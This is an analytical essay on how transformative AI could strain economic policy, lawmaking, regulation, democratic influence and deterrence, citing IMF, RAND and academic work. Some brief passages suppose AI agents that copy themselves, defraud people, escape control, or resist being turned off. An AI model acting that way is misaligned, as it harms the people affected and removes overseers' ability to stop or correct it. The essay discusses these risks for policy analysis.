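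But people might not want to live like that. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 per cent thought it would be mostly bad if robots did most jobs, because people need work for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should then get an income, 39 per cent chose guaranteed public jobs and 31 per cent a monthly payment. Dynan and colleagues think that caring for older people and children would suit a public jobs programme better than construction, which now needs more skill and equipment than it did in the 1930s. That would work only while people preferred human carers to machines.

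### Monetary policy

A central bank raises interest rates when spending may exceed what the economy can produce, and cuts them when workers and machines are idle. To tell which is happening, it needs an idea of how much unemployment is normal, how prices reflect demand, and what the neutral interest rate is. The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

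High unemployment usually means the economy has slack, so cutting interest rates can create jobs without much inflation. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent while output grows by 15 per cent a year. The extra unemployment in the model comes from office workers who can't move quickly enough into other jobs, not from a shortage of spending, and lower interest rates don't give those workers the skills that other jobs require.

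A central bank could set interest rates far too high or too low if it misjudged the cause of unemployment and the neutral rate. Under a simple version of the Taylor rule, a common guide for setting rates, a bank with inflation on target at 2 per cent adds the neutral rate to inflation and subtracts one point for each point of unemployment above normal. If the neutral rate is 1 per cent and the bank treats all 8.1 points of extra unemployment as slack, it should set a rate of 1 + 2 − 8.1, or about −5 per cent. If it instead treats the extra unemployment as a mismatch of skills and thinks the neutral rate has risen to 5 per cent, it should set a rate of 7 per cent, about 12 points higher, from the same statistics.

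In *Transformative AI*, a keynote speech at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) described two opposing pressures on the neutral interest rate. Companies that borrow to build data centres push it up, while workers who fear for their jobs and save more push it down. Once machines can build machines, he expects the upward pressure to be stronger. The neutral rate would then equal the rate at which machines multiply minus the rate at which they wear out. If a stock of machines could produce another 30 per cent of itself in a year while 5 per cent of it wore out, the neutral rate would be 25 per cent.

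Inflation figures would also become harder to interpret. Korinek expects machine-made goods to get steadily cheaper while anything that needs human labour remains scarce. If households overall spent half their money on goods whose prices fell by 10 per cent a year and half on services whose prices rose by 14 per cent, average inflation would be 2 per cent. A central bank with a 2 per cent target would appear to have succeeded, although hardly anyone's cost of living would be rising at that rate. A pensioner who spent most of her income on care, for example, would quickly get poorer.

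Some writers fear a collapse in demand instead. In February 2026 a widely read essay by Citrini imagined an economy in which AI keeps raising output while laid-off workers stop spending. The economist Basil Halperin rejected this in a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), arguing that the income from production has to go to someone. That is true, but the people who receive the income may want to save more than companies want to invest, and then spending can fall short. Dynan and colleagues see that risk in their harshest scenario, because the rich save a larger share of their income. A shortfall seems unlikely while AI companies are borrowing enormous sums, but it could become serious after the building boom ends.

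More accurate forecasts of AI's abilities might not help central banks much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a survey by Karger and colleagues, collected predictions from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The economics blog Money and Banking reports that disagreement about how AI's capabilities would affect the economy accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in forecasts of growth in 2030, but that was about 50 times as much as disagreement about the capabilities themselves.

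A central bank could probably still control the value of money after a break. It is less clear whether it should aim for 2 per cent inflation. The economist George Selgin has argued for letting prices fall when productivity rises, so that people share in the gains. If a central bank kept total money income growing by 4 per cent a year while output grew by 15 per cent, prices would fall by about 10 per cent a year. Anyone on a fixed cash benefit would gain, but people without a cash income would not. Providing an income for people who have lost their jobs is a task for fiscal policy, and Korinek argues that leaving it to the treasury would free the central bank to concentrate on the economy as a whole.

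### The appraisal of long-term investment

When a government considers a new railway or flood barrier, it compares costs today with benefits that may arrive decades later. Economists reduce the weight of later benefits with a discount rate, often using the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = impatience + η × growth

Impatience is the rate at which people discount benefits simply because they come later. η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1.5, an extra pound is worth about 35 per cent as much to someone whose consumption has doubled.

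With impatience of 1 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, the discount rate is 1 + 1.5 × 2, or 4 per cent. With growth of 15 per cent, it is 23.5 per cent. Under continuous compounding, a benefit ten years away has a weight of 0.67 at the lower growth rate and 0.10 at the higher one. If fast growth were certain, hardly any long-term project would be worth building, because the people it benefited would be rich anyway.

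Now suppose that the two futures are equally likely. The expected value of the benefit depends on the average of the two weights, which is 0.38 and corresponds to a discount rate of 9.6 per cent. Averaging the two discount rates instead would give a rate of 13.75 per cent and a weight of 0.25, which is too low. Over thirty years the weights are 0.30 and less than 0.001, and their average corresponds to a rate of only 6.3 per cent. The slow future accounts for more of the average the further ahead a planner looks, because people would still need the money in that future.

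So the possibility of explosive growth reduces the value of long-term projects by less than one might expect. If slow and explosive growth are equally likely, a sure benefit always keeps at least half the weight it would have if slow growth were certain. That fraction depends on the odds of explosive growth, and there is no agreement on those odds.

Few benefits are certain, though. A railway that takes commuters to offices might be useless after a break, while a new power line might be three times as useful. If each would produce a benefit of 1 ten years from now in the slow future, then at even odds of a break, the railway is worth 0.34 today and the power line 0.48. A planner who changed the discount rate but kept the old passenger forecasts would miss this difference.

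The discount rate that the Ramsey rule gives also depends on whose consumption is growing. In the extreme scenario the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, but cognitive workers earn slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026. For a household whose consumption doesn't grow, the rule gives a discount rate of 1 per cent. A benefit ten years away then has a weight of about 0.90, so the case for investing on that household's behalf hardly changes.

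### What interest rates reveal

The Ramsey rule also describes how investors should behave. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish add that people who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Expecting either outcome should therefore raise real interest rates (interest rates after inflation).

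In 2023, when real interest rates were low, *AGI and the EMH* concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. By March 2026 the 30-year real rate in the United States had reached 2.75 per cent, which Halperin, a co-author, called the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal range. He uses growth of roughly 30 per cent a year as his benchmark for transformative AI, and thinks markets would look very different if investors were confident that it was coming soon. He concedes that interest rates can't be used to reliably distinguish growth of 5 per cent from growth of 2 or 3.

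Low rates are also consistent with a modest chance of a break. Under the Ramsey rule with the same numbers as before, if investors see a 10 per cent chance that growth will jump to 15 per cent at once and stay there for thirty years, the 30-year rate rises from 4 per cent to only about 4.35 per cent. Almost any change in inflation policy or government borrowing could hide a movement of that size. Even a 50 per cent chance would raise the rate only to 6.3 per cent, because a safe bond is worth most if growth stays slow. Low rates are decent evidence that investors don't confidently expect an imminent break, but they shouldn't much reassure a planner who is worried about a one-in-ten chance.

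It is also unclear whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. In Caleb Maresca's model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In models of this kind, most of the gains go to owners of risky assets, while the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to get poorer and so save more.

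Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around the releases of 30 major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the returns investors get for holding the bonds, fell for about six weeks, with an average fall of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

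The simple theory predicts the opposite for good news about AI. Under the Ramsey rule, falling yields would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of either utopia or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that investors expect AI to improve public finances, which makes government debt safer, so they accept a lower return on it. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Their study does suggest that bond investors take AI seriously, but if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields aren't strong evidence that investors expect nothing to happen.

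### Public debt

Whether a government can carry its debt depends on the interest rate it pays and the growth rate of the economy. Suppose it owes 100 per cent of GDP and taxes cover all its spending except interest. If the interest rate is 4 per cent and growth is 2 per cent, the debt rises to about 102 per cent of GDP after a year. If growth exceeds the interest rate, the debt shrinks relative to GDP without any repayment.

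Explosive growth would not necessarily solve the problem, because the outcome depends on when the government borrowed. If growth jumps to 15 per cent and all the debt is in long-term bonds at 4 per cent, the debt falls to about 90 per cent of GDP within a year. If the government has to refinance all of it at the Ramsey rate of 23.5 per cent, the debt rises to about 107 per cent. In Maresca's scenario, with 11 per cent growth and a safe rate near zero, the debt falls to 90 per cent even with constant refinancing. Whether a break lowers or raises the debt ratio could therefore depend on which theory of interest rates is right and how many of the government's bonds fall due soon. Selling long-term bonds before a break would protect a government against having to refinance at high rates, at some extra cost if the break never came.

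Dynan and colleagues estimate the effect of much slower change on the US federal budget. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion, the debt would reach about 136 per cent. If the gains go only to the richest fifth of households, who pay higher tax rates, it would reach 126 per cent.

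In the harshest scenario, AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth, but all the extra income goes to capital. The debt still reaches 126 per cent, because the lower tax rate on capital cancels out the faster growth. If the richest fifth received the same gains as a mixture of wages and capital income, the debt would fall to about 81 per cent. The debt therefore depends about as much on who receives the income, and in what form, as on how fast the economy grows.

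Even these improvements may not last. In the proportional scenario, debt falls by 39 points, 30 of them because public spending grows more slowly than the economy. Spending lags partly because American pensions already being paid rise with prices rather than wages, and partly because of how the budget office makes its projections. But Congress has let many kinds of spending keep up with GDP for decades, and if it continued to do so, much of the gain would disappear. Dynan and colleagues found that economic theory gives no clear answer on whether expected growth justifies larger deficits now, since it also offers a reason to save more when investment pays well.

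None of their scenarios involves a sudden break. In the harshest one, GDP after thirty years is 35 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches almost the same increase by 2030.

### Have flexible frameworks coped before?

David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin, doubts the more dramatic predictions because institutions adapt. If millions of people lost their jobs for good, he argues, voters would demand help and Congress would send cheques. The long record of growth supports him to some extent. Output per person in the United States has risen at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, through electrification and computers. Over the past six decades, federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP. Governments changed tax rates, benefits and the rules of central banking many times in that time.

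Many forecasters expect AI to strain present policy frameworks no more than past changes did. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expects growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with official and private medium-run forecasts of about 2.0 per cent, even though respondents also expect large advances in AI by 2030. If they are right, ordinary adjustments to taxes and benefits will be enough.

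The record of adaptation is less reassuring given how long it took. During the Depression, the US government created public jobs for millions of people and founded Social Security partly to coax older workers into retirement, but unemployment still exceeded 14 per cent in every year from 1931 to 1940. In the pandemic, the government extended unemployment insurance to people it normally excludes and paid them quickly, but the overloaded system made many errors and paid many fraudulent claims. Both crises ended with most adults back in paid work, so the government never had to find a permanent replacement for wages.

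Adaptation also depends on who has political influence. Korinek and colleagues observe that compensation for the losers from technological change or trade mostly doesn't happen on its own. Many American workers who lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition never recovered, although the country could have afforded to help them. A crisis that hits most voters at once, as the pandemic did, is more likely to produce a fast response than one that eliminates call-centre jobs one year and paralegal jobs the next.

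Small programmes can make a later response faster. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, recommend starting wage insurance and better training on a limited scale, or buying modest amounts of company shares for the public, and expanding these measures if AI turns out to be disruptive. A small wage-insurance scheme would give officials working software, trained staff and a legal definition of who qualifies. The United States had much of this until it let its scheme for trade-displaced workers lapse, and would now have to rebuild what it lost before helping workers who lost their jobs to AI.

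## Which assumptions of government and law would fail?

An institution is baseless if it relies on a fact about society that is no longer true, and giving it more time or resources would not help. A medieval king, for example, listened to his barons because he needed their knights. Once he could hire soldiers for cash, the barons lost much of their hold over him, and meeting him more often would not have restored it. By contrast, a court with a ten-year backlog is too slow, and more judges would fix it. The United States could likewise rebuild its lapsed wage-insurance scheme, given a few years and a Congress willing to pay for it.

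A singularity could make some institutions too slow and undermine the assumptions on which others rest. Lawmakers assume that they can write rules about as fast as the world changes, and citizens assume that their government needs them. Regulators assume that the state is more powerful than the firms they supervise. Courts and generals assume that they can identify who acted and who will be held responsible.

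### Lawmaking in a compressed century

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

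Faster technological progress doesn't make people think, argue or learn any faster. If it did, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of normal technical progress in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. When the paper was written, the cost of running an AI system of a given quality was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run such systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, those trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year. If AI were already doing as much research as people, total research effort would grow about thirteenfold in the following year.

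Thirteen times the research effort would bring less than thirteen times the progress, because ideas get harder to find and some experiments can't be sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than particle physics or drug development. But even a threefold acceleration would strain a legislature.

The EU's AI Act shows how long careful legislation takes today. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and lawmakers adopted it in 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*. So the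 first group will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal. At the speed of the compressed century, technology would advance in that time about as much as it did from 1925 to 1991.

The delay had ordinary causes. The Commission pointed to member states that had not implemented the Act, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* reports that lawmakers also wanted to wait for the necessary technical standards.

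The Commission submitted the postponement on 19 November 2025, according to a Council of the EU note on the *Draft Regulation* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The EU can evidently pass a law in eight months when it has to, although a delay is much easier to draft than a set of duties.

Even a law passed in time can quickly go out of date. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. A company that needed 10^25 operations to train a model could therefore train an equally capable one two years later with about a ninth as many, well below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament,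 but it must first notice that the threshold is out of date.

Governments can move much faster in an emergency. Britain's Coronavirus Act went from introduction to royal assent in six days in March 2020, which is evidence against the claim that law is inherently slow. But officials had already drafted much of the Act for an influenza pandemic, and its powers were mostly blunt and temporary. Parliament also had only one emergency to deal with. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapid succession of decisions that are hard to reverse, and a legislature that used emergency powers for each one would not return to ordinary scrutiny.

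AI could also speed up administration. An AI system could probably draft a bill like the AI Act in an afternoon, check it against existing law and answer thousands of public comments by the next morning. But much of the time the Act took, from 2021 to 2024, went on getting governments and members of parliament to agree. People need time to find out how a law would affect them, to object and to change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers would help significantly, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the speed of good decisions.

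All this makes legislatures too slow, but the reasons for having them remain. They would still work if technology paused for a few years, or if AI spread through the economy as gradually as electricity did.

### Do governments need their citizens?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without a sudden break or a rebellion by machines. People influence governments deliberately, by voting and protesting, but also without trying to, because states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The paper suggests that the second kind of influence may matter more. A state that wants a productive economy has a reason to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Nobody has seen a modern state without this dependence, so it is easy to underestimate its effects.

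AI could weaken a government's dependence on its people. If machines do most of the work, the state gets more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so it has less financial reason to educate its citizens. If machines do the policing and fighting, the government doesn't have to worry that its forces will refuse an order. Such a refusal helped defeat the Soviet coup of August 1991, when elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If officials also rely on AI to draft, interpret and apply the law, fewer people can soften a harsh rule or resist an unlawful one. Elections could continue but have less and less influence on what the government does.

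People could become disempowered without anyone intending it. A ministry might automate to save money, and an army might automate because a rival has. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but can't steer their society. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. Kulveit and colleagues see no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

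Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people produce a return or can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Once AI produces the return, a government has no economic reason to pay for schools, even if parents would still prefer human teachers. Competition between states makes matters worse, because a country that taxes its AI companies to pay everybody an income could fall behind one that spends the money on more AI.

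McInnes and colleagues give an example from the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, which concentrated power. Ironworking let rulers arm large infantry forces, and economic inequality fell. On this reading, people gain influence when armies need many of them, so highly automated armies would tend to reduce that influence.

### The evidence from oil states

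A "rentier state" gets its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its people. Many of these states grow more slowly and have more poverty than economies with many industries, a pattern called the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments similar incentives.

Autocracies with similar resource income can differ widely in how well they provide for their citizens. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president controlled the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states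 when they face a credible threat of revolt.

Norway is a harder case for the theory. It gets about 30 per cent of its public revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But it was a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already very democratic did not.

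Drago and Laine also cite the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example, where most people are extremely poor despite more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals. The example is weak because minerals still in the ground can't free a government from needing taxpayers. War and misrule could explain both the poverty and the dependence on mining, since few other industries survive in a country without working courts. Such reverse causation makes it hard to tell how much damage resources do by themselves.

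The oil evidence supports a more limited claim than Drago and Laine's. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens often neglect those citizens, but strong democratic institutions can prevent this if they exist before the oil wealth arrives. Most rich democracies would enter an AI transition with such institutions, and with educated voters who own houses and pensions, which puts them closer to Norway than to Equatorial Guinea.

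But oil states still need officials and engineers, and even Equatorial Guinea's president needs guards who will obey him. No country has yet tested whether democratic institutions survive when the state needs hardly anyone. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove the threat of revolt that may have helped ordinary Omanis. If they are right, the future is more dangerous than the example of the oil states suggests.

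### Votes without work

Pensioners are the best counterexample to the argument that political influence depends on usefulness. They do little paid work and no military service, but politicians court them because they vote. A country of people living on a public income might have similar politics, with voters fiercely guarding their benefits.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes count only because other people enforce the result. Election officials count the ballots, judges settle disputes, and soldiers would probably not obey a government that ignored the result. The disagreement is about whether elections can protect people after machines have taken over administration and the use of force. Evidence from existing democracies can't settle this, because people still do both there.

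A second objection is that a rich society can afford to be generous. If output per person rose tenfold, a tenth of it would give everybody today's average standard of living, and the elites would need little goodwill to give that much away. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would reduce the harm, but they don't think any level of wealth would end greed or rivalry between states. Even a comfortable income is also a poor substitute for political power if others can withdraw it at any time.

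*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while people still do a large share of the work, governments will keep needing them. Drago and Laine themselves list things that could slow automation, including regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers.

But slow diffusion is a weaker reply to the worry about gradual disempowerment than to the worry about lawmaking. It gives legislatures the time they need, but disempowerment can also happen slowly, and people may be less likely to resist a change that never produces an emergency. A slow transition helps only if voters use the extra years to secure their position.

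### Regulators and the firms they regulate

Regulators have always known less than the firms they supervise. A drug regulator deals with this by requiring a company to test a medicine and hand over the results before selling it. That works partly because a trial can take years without the medicine changing. An AI company might replace its system before a trial of that length ended.

Jim Mitre, who leads work on global and emerging risks at RAND, put a more extreme case to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. In a video of the testimony, he adds that the government isn't developing this technology itself, so its security officials need to learn what the technology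 can do. He wants them to have enough computing power to experiment with it directly.

The state is still stronger in one sense, because a data centre needs land, electricity and chips, and police can enter it. The EU is also giving its AI Office more authority. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the office will be the only authority responsible for many systems built on general-purpose models when one corporate group develops both the model and the system.

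Legal power is less useful when a government depends on the company it regulates. Suppose one AI company pays a fifth of a country's taxes, defends its networks and runs the software in its tax office. A minister could still order the company to shut down its main system for a month, but this would weaken the country's defences and reduce its tax revenue. Ministers would know this even if the company did no lobbying. They would also be at a disadvantage if their advisers used the company's models to judge whether those models were safe.

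A lack of information slows a regulator down, but expert staff, inspections and a legal duty to disclose can fix that. If the government depends on a single company, however, the regulator loses the basis of its authority. The government then needs several competing suppliers, or systems it can run without the company's help. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties.

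### Persons, owners and liable parties

When someone is harmed, a court looks for the person who caused the harm or the owner of whatever did. Suppose an AI agent earns money by trading, rents computers in several countries and copies itself onto them, and one copy defrauds a pensioner. The developer may have had no contact with that copy, the customer who started the original may have died, and the computers' owners may know nothing about the fraud. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may in effect own themselves.

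The best reply is that lawyers have stretched these categories before. A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court, although it has no body or conscience. The owner of a dangerous animal can be liable for injuries it causes, even if the owner was not careless. Legislators could make whoever launches an AI agent liable in the same way, require insurance, and forbid agents with no registered owner.

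This would cover most cases in which a human or a company benefits from the agent. It would not deal with an agent that has escaped everyone's control, because fining its last owner doesn't stop it. Imprisonment would do little to stop an agent that can run elsewhere as a copy. The authorities would need a technical way to find and stop it, which a better liability law can't provide.

Copying could also undermine equal voting rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the rights of digital beings among the questions that need new institutions. If some AI systems deserved moral consideration, people might want to give them legal rights, perhaps including a vote. But "one person, one vote" works because nobody can create a million adult citizens before an election. If digital citizens could be copied cheaply, the richest party could buy a majority. Lawmakers would have to find an alternative to giving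 each citizen an equal vote, or separate legal protection from the right to vote.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could make the law too complex for people to follow. Few people read the tax code, and many already need a lawyer for a dispute. An AI adviser could make legal help much cheaper, but it could also leave citizens unable to check whether the advice was right, especially if a similar system had drafted the law and would judge the case.

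### Deterrence between states

Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation that a country can retaliate after an attack. Mitre's testimony, which draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, describes five problems that could arise from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or greater ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Each problem could undermine a condition that deterrence depends on.

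| Problem | What might happen | What deterrence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A first cyberstrike disables the victim's ability to strike back in kind | Retaliation survives an attack |
| Systemic shifts | Hidden forces become easier to find, or large numbers start to beat precision | Each side can judge the other's strength |
| Empowered non-experts | AI explains to untrained people how to make dangerous weapons | Few actors can do enormous harm |
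| Artificial entities | An AI acts independently and resists attempts to turn it off | Attackers have something to lose |
| Instability | States race for AGI and misread one another | Waiting looks safer than attacking |

Mitre says these things might happen but gives no probabilities. A wonder weapon would have to be extraordinarily reliable to make a nuclear attack attractive. If the harm from retaliation would be 100 times as great as the gain from victory, attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of preventing retaliation was above 99 per cent. No government could test a weapon well enough to be that sure, particularly against submarines and other forces that don't depend on a vulnerable network.

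That calculation is less reassuring for a country that fears the weapon it thinks its rival will soon have. Waiting then also risks disaster, so attacking early can look like the lesser evil, even if the rival's weapon doesn't work or doesn't exist. Mitre stresses that states may act on perceived capabilities, and that a miscalculation could lead to a pre-emptive attack.

Slow diffusion would also give rivals time to respond to a systemic shift. Mitre cites historical evidence that adopting a new military technology widely matters more than inventing it first. Wide adoption takes time because armies have to buy equipment, retrain people and change their tactics. Slow diffusion would give less protection against malware that one team could use on the day it was finished.

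According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one of these problems could make another worse. For example, a government that restricted its best models to a secret military project to keep them from terrorists might convince a rival that it was building a wonder weapon.

Negotiations between states may be too slow, in which case permanent hotlines and agreements drafted in advance would help. A small terrorist group or an uncontrolled AI would be hard to deter, because it may have no capital city to threaten. Governments would have to rely instead on making attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive.

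### When one remedy undermines another

Automation could make a slow state faster. Machines could process claims overnight, inspect every factory and respond to a cyberattack in seconds. But the human officials who slow the state down can also question an order, leak a document or refuse to sign. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that replaced them all would probably be less accountable.

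A sensible government would therefore automate some tasks much sooner than others. Citizens would lose little influence if it replaced the clerks who check addresses on benefit claims, but they could lose a great deal if it replaced judges, election officials, the officers who decide whether to fire on a crowd, or anyone with the power to detain people. Rivalry with other states would make it hard to limit automation in the army, where a delay of a few seconds might lose a battle.

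Redistribution can backfire in a similar way. A public income would replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also give the state economic leverage over people who no longer had any over it. Company shares that citizens owned outright would be harder to take away than a monthly payment, though a determined government could still seize them. Drago and Laine want technology that keeps people economically useful for as long as possible, and eventually AI systems that answer to individual users. The first kind of technology would do little good if machines came to do every job better and more cheaply.

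The two kinds of failure also differ in how long a fix can wait. A government can hire more inspectors or shorten a consultation after trouble starts, though the delay does some harm. Citizens who want a guaranteed share of AI profits, or a law that keeps people in command of the police, need to win it while the state still depends on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion, while nobody knows who would end up with the most power.

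## What do scenario exercises show?

Governments can't try out life after a singularity, so planners can only describe such a future in detail and ask how a policy or a group of officials would cope with it. The IMF, the British government, RAND and several smaller groups have done this for advanced AI. Their exercises bear on the claim that governments could not rebuild their policies in time, because researchers can watch experienced people respond to an imaginary but sudden break with the past.

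### Where the method comes from

The strategist Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND in the 1950s. No two nuclear powers had fought each other, so records of past wars were little help. Kahn wrote out, step by step, how a crisis might begin, how each side might respond and what the survivors would face. He took the word "scenario" from the film industry.

Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. As Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, Shell's first attempts only combined obvious uncertainties, and managers found nothing in them to act on. He then looked for the later effects of events that had already happened, much as heavy rain on the upper Ganges means a flood downstream some days later. Some oil exporters already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had a reason to leave oil in the ground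 while demand kept rising. Before the crisis of October 1973, Wack's team warned Shell's managers of a sharp rise in the oil price, and by January 1974 the price had roughly quadrupled.

Planners who use the method start from a decision. Suppose a labour ministry has to decide whether to spend ten years retraining office workers as electricians. Its planners list the forces that could affect the result and set aside those they can predict fairly well, such as how many electricians will retire. That leaves two uncertain forces, which are how fast AI takes over office work and how soon robots can wire a building. Combining a fast and a slow version of each gives four futures.

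The programme does well in only one of the four scenarios. If office jobs disappear quickly and robots arrive late, the country gets the electricians it needs. If office jobs last, many trainees will have left work they could have kept. If robots arrive early, the new electricians have to compete with machines, whether or not office jobs last. The ministry might therefore start with a smaller intake and shorter courses, and watch for warning signs such as a fall in the price of robots that can do electrical work.

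With more uncertainties, the number of possible futures quickly becomes unmanageable. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how British officials narrowed them down in 2023. They chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 2^5 = 32 combinations. They removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 update keeps five scenarios but treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty. AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. The scenarios have no probabilities and leave out any action by the British government, so departments can test their own policies in them.

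Scenario exercises are weakest when they remove combinations that seem incoherent. Ten years ago, an economist might well have ruled out a future with 12 per cent unemployment and 15 per cent growth, yet the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues has both. RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* relies less on this step because a computer generates thousands of futures, but someone still has to choose the model and a rule for ranking policies.

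The British scenarios are exploratory, meaning they describe what might happen so that officials can test plans against it. In a crisis game, players decide how to respond to one event, usually with too little information and time. Other writers start with a future they want and work out which decisions would lead to it. Readers will be needlessly frightened if they mistake a crisis game for a forecast, and will think a writer naive if they read that writer's desired future as an exploratory scenario.

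### One technology, two speeds

In December 2025 the IMF and Korinek's research initiative at the University of Virginia ran an exploratory exercise on the economics of AI. About 50 people, most of them IMF staff, worked in six groups (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*). In the first session each group assumed that governments would change nothing, and in the second it discussed how governments would or should respond.

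The groups considered two futures in which the technology is the same and only its adoption differs. In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and can do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s. This timetable matched that of the heads of leading AI companies and was much faster than the typical economic forecast. On the slower path, which the organisers called the baseline, regulation, public hostility and infrastructure shortages hold AI back. On the "runaway" path, firms adopt it everywhere with little supervision, and robots build more robots.

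Participants expected higher productivity and widespread job losses on both paths. On the slower path, they expected more of the losses to fall on the young, because licences, unions and political protection help older workers keep their jobs. They thought rich countries on the runaway path would need fewer migrants and have more political reason to keep them out, while on the slower path people who lose their jobs to AI might move to countries where machines have not yet taken over the same work. Participants also thought financial trouble could come well before most of the gains, because companies borrow and investors bid up shares in anticipation of profits that may take years to arrive.

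Barhoumi and colleagues recommend several measures for both paths, including benefits that don't depend on having a job, better taxation of capital income without a crude "robot tax", and nearly real-time data on AI use. They consider administrative competence a binding constraint. A country whose tax office can't track company profits now would struggle to replace lost payroll taxes later.

The design's main omission is slower technical progress. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) had recommended preparing for business as usual, AGI in twenty years and AGI in five, and gave each a probability of more than 10 per cent. The IMF exercise kept only the fastest timetable. This was a sensible way to stop participants from spending the day arguing about whether AI would improve, and it suited the organisers' aim of preparing for events outside normal experience. But a policy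 that suits both paths has been tested only against different speeds of adoption, and it might be wasteful if AI stalled.

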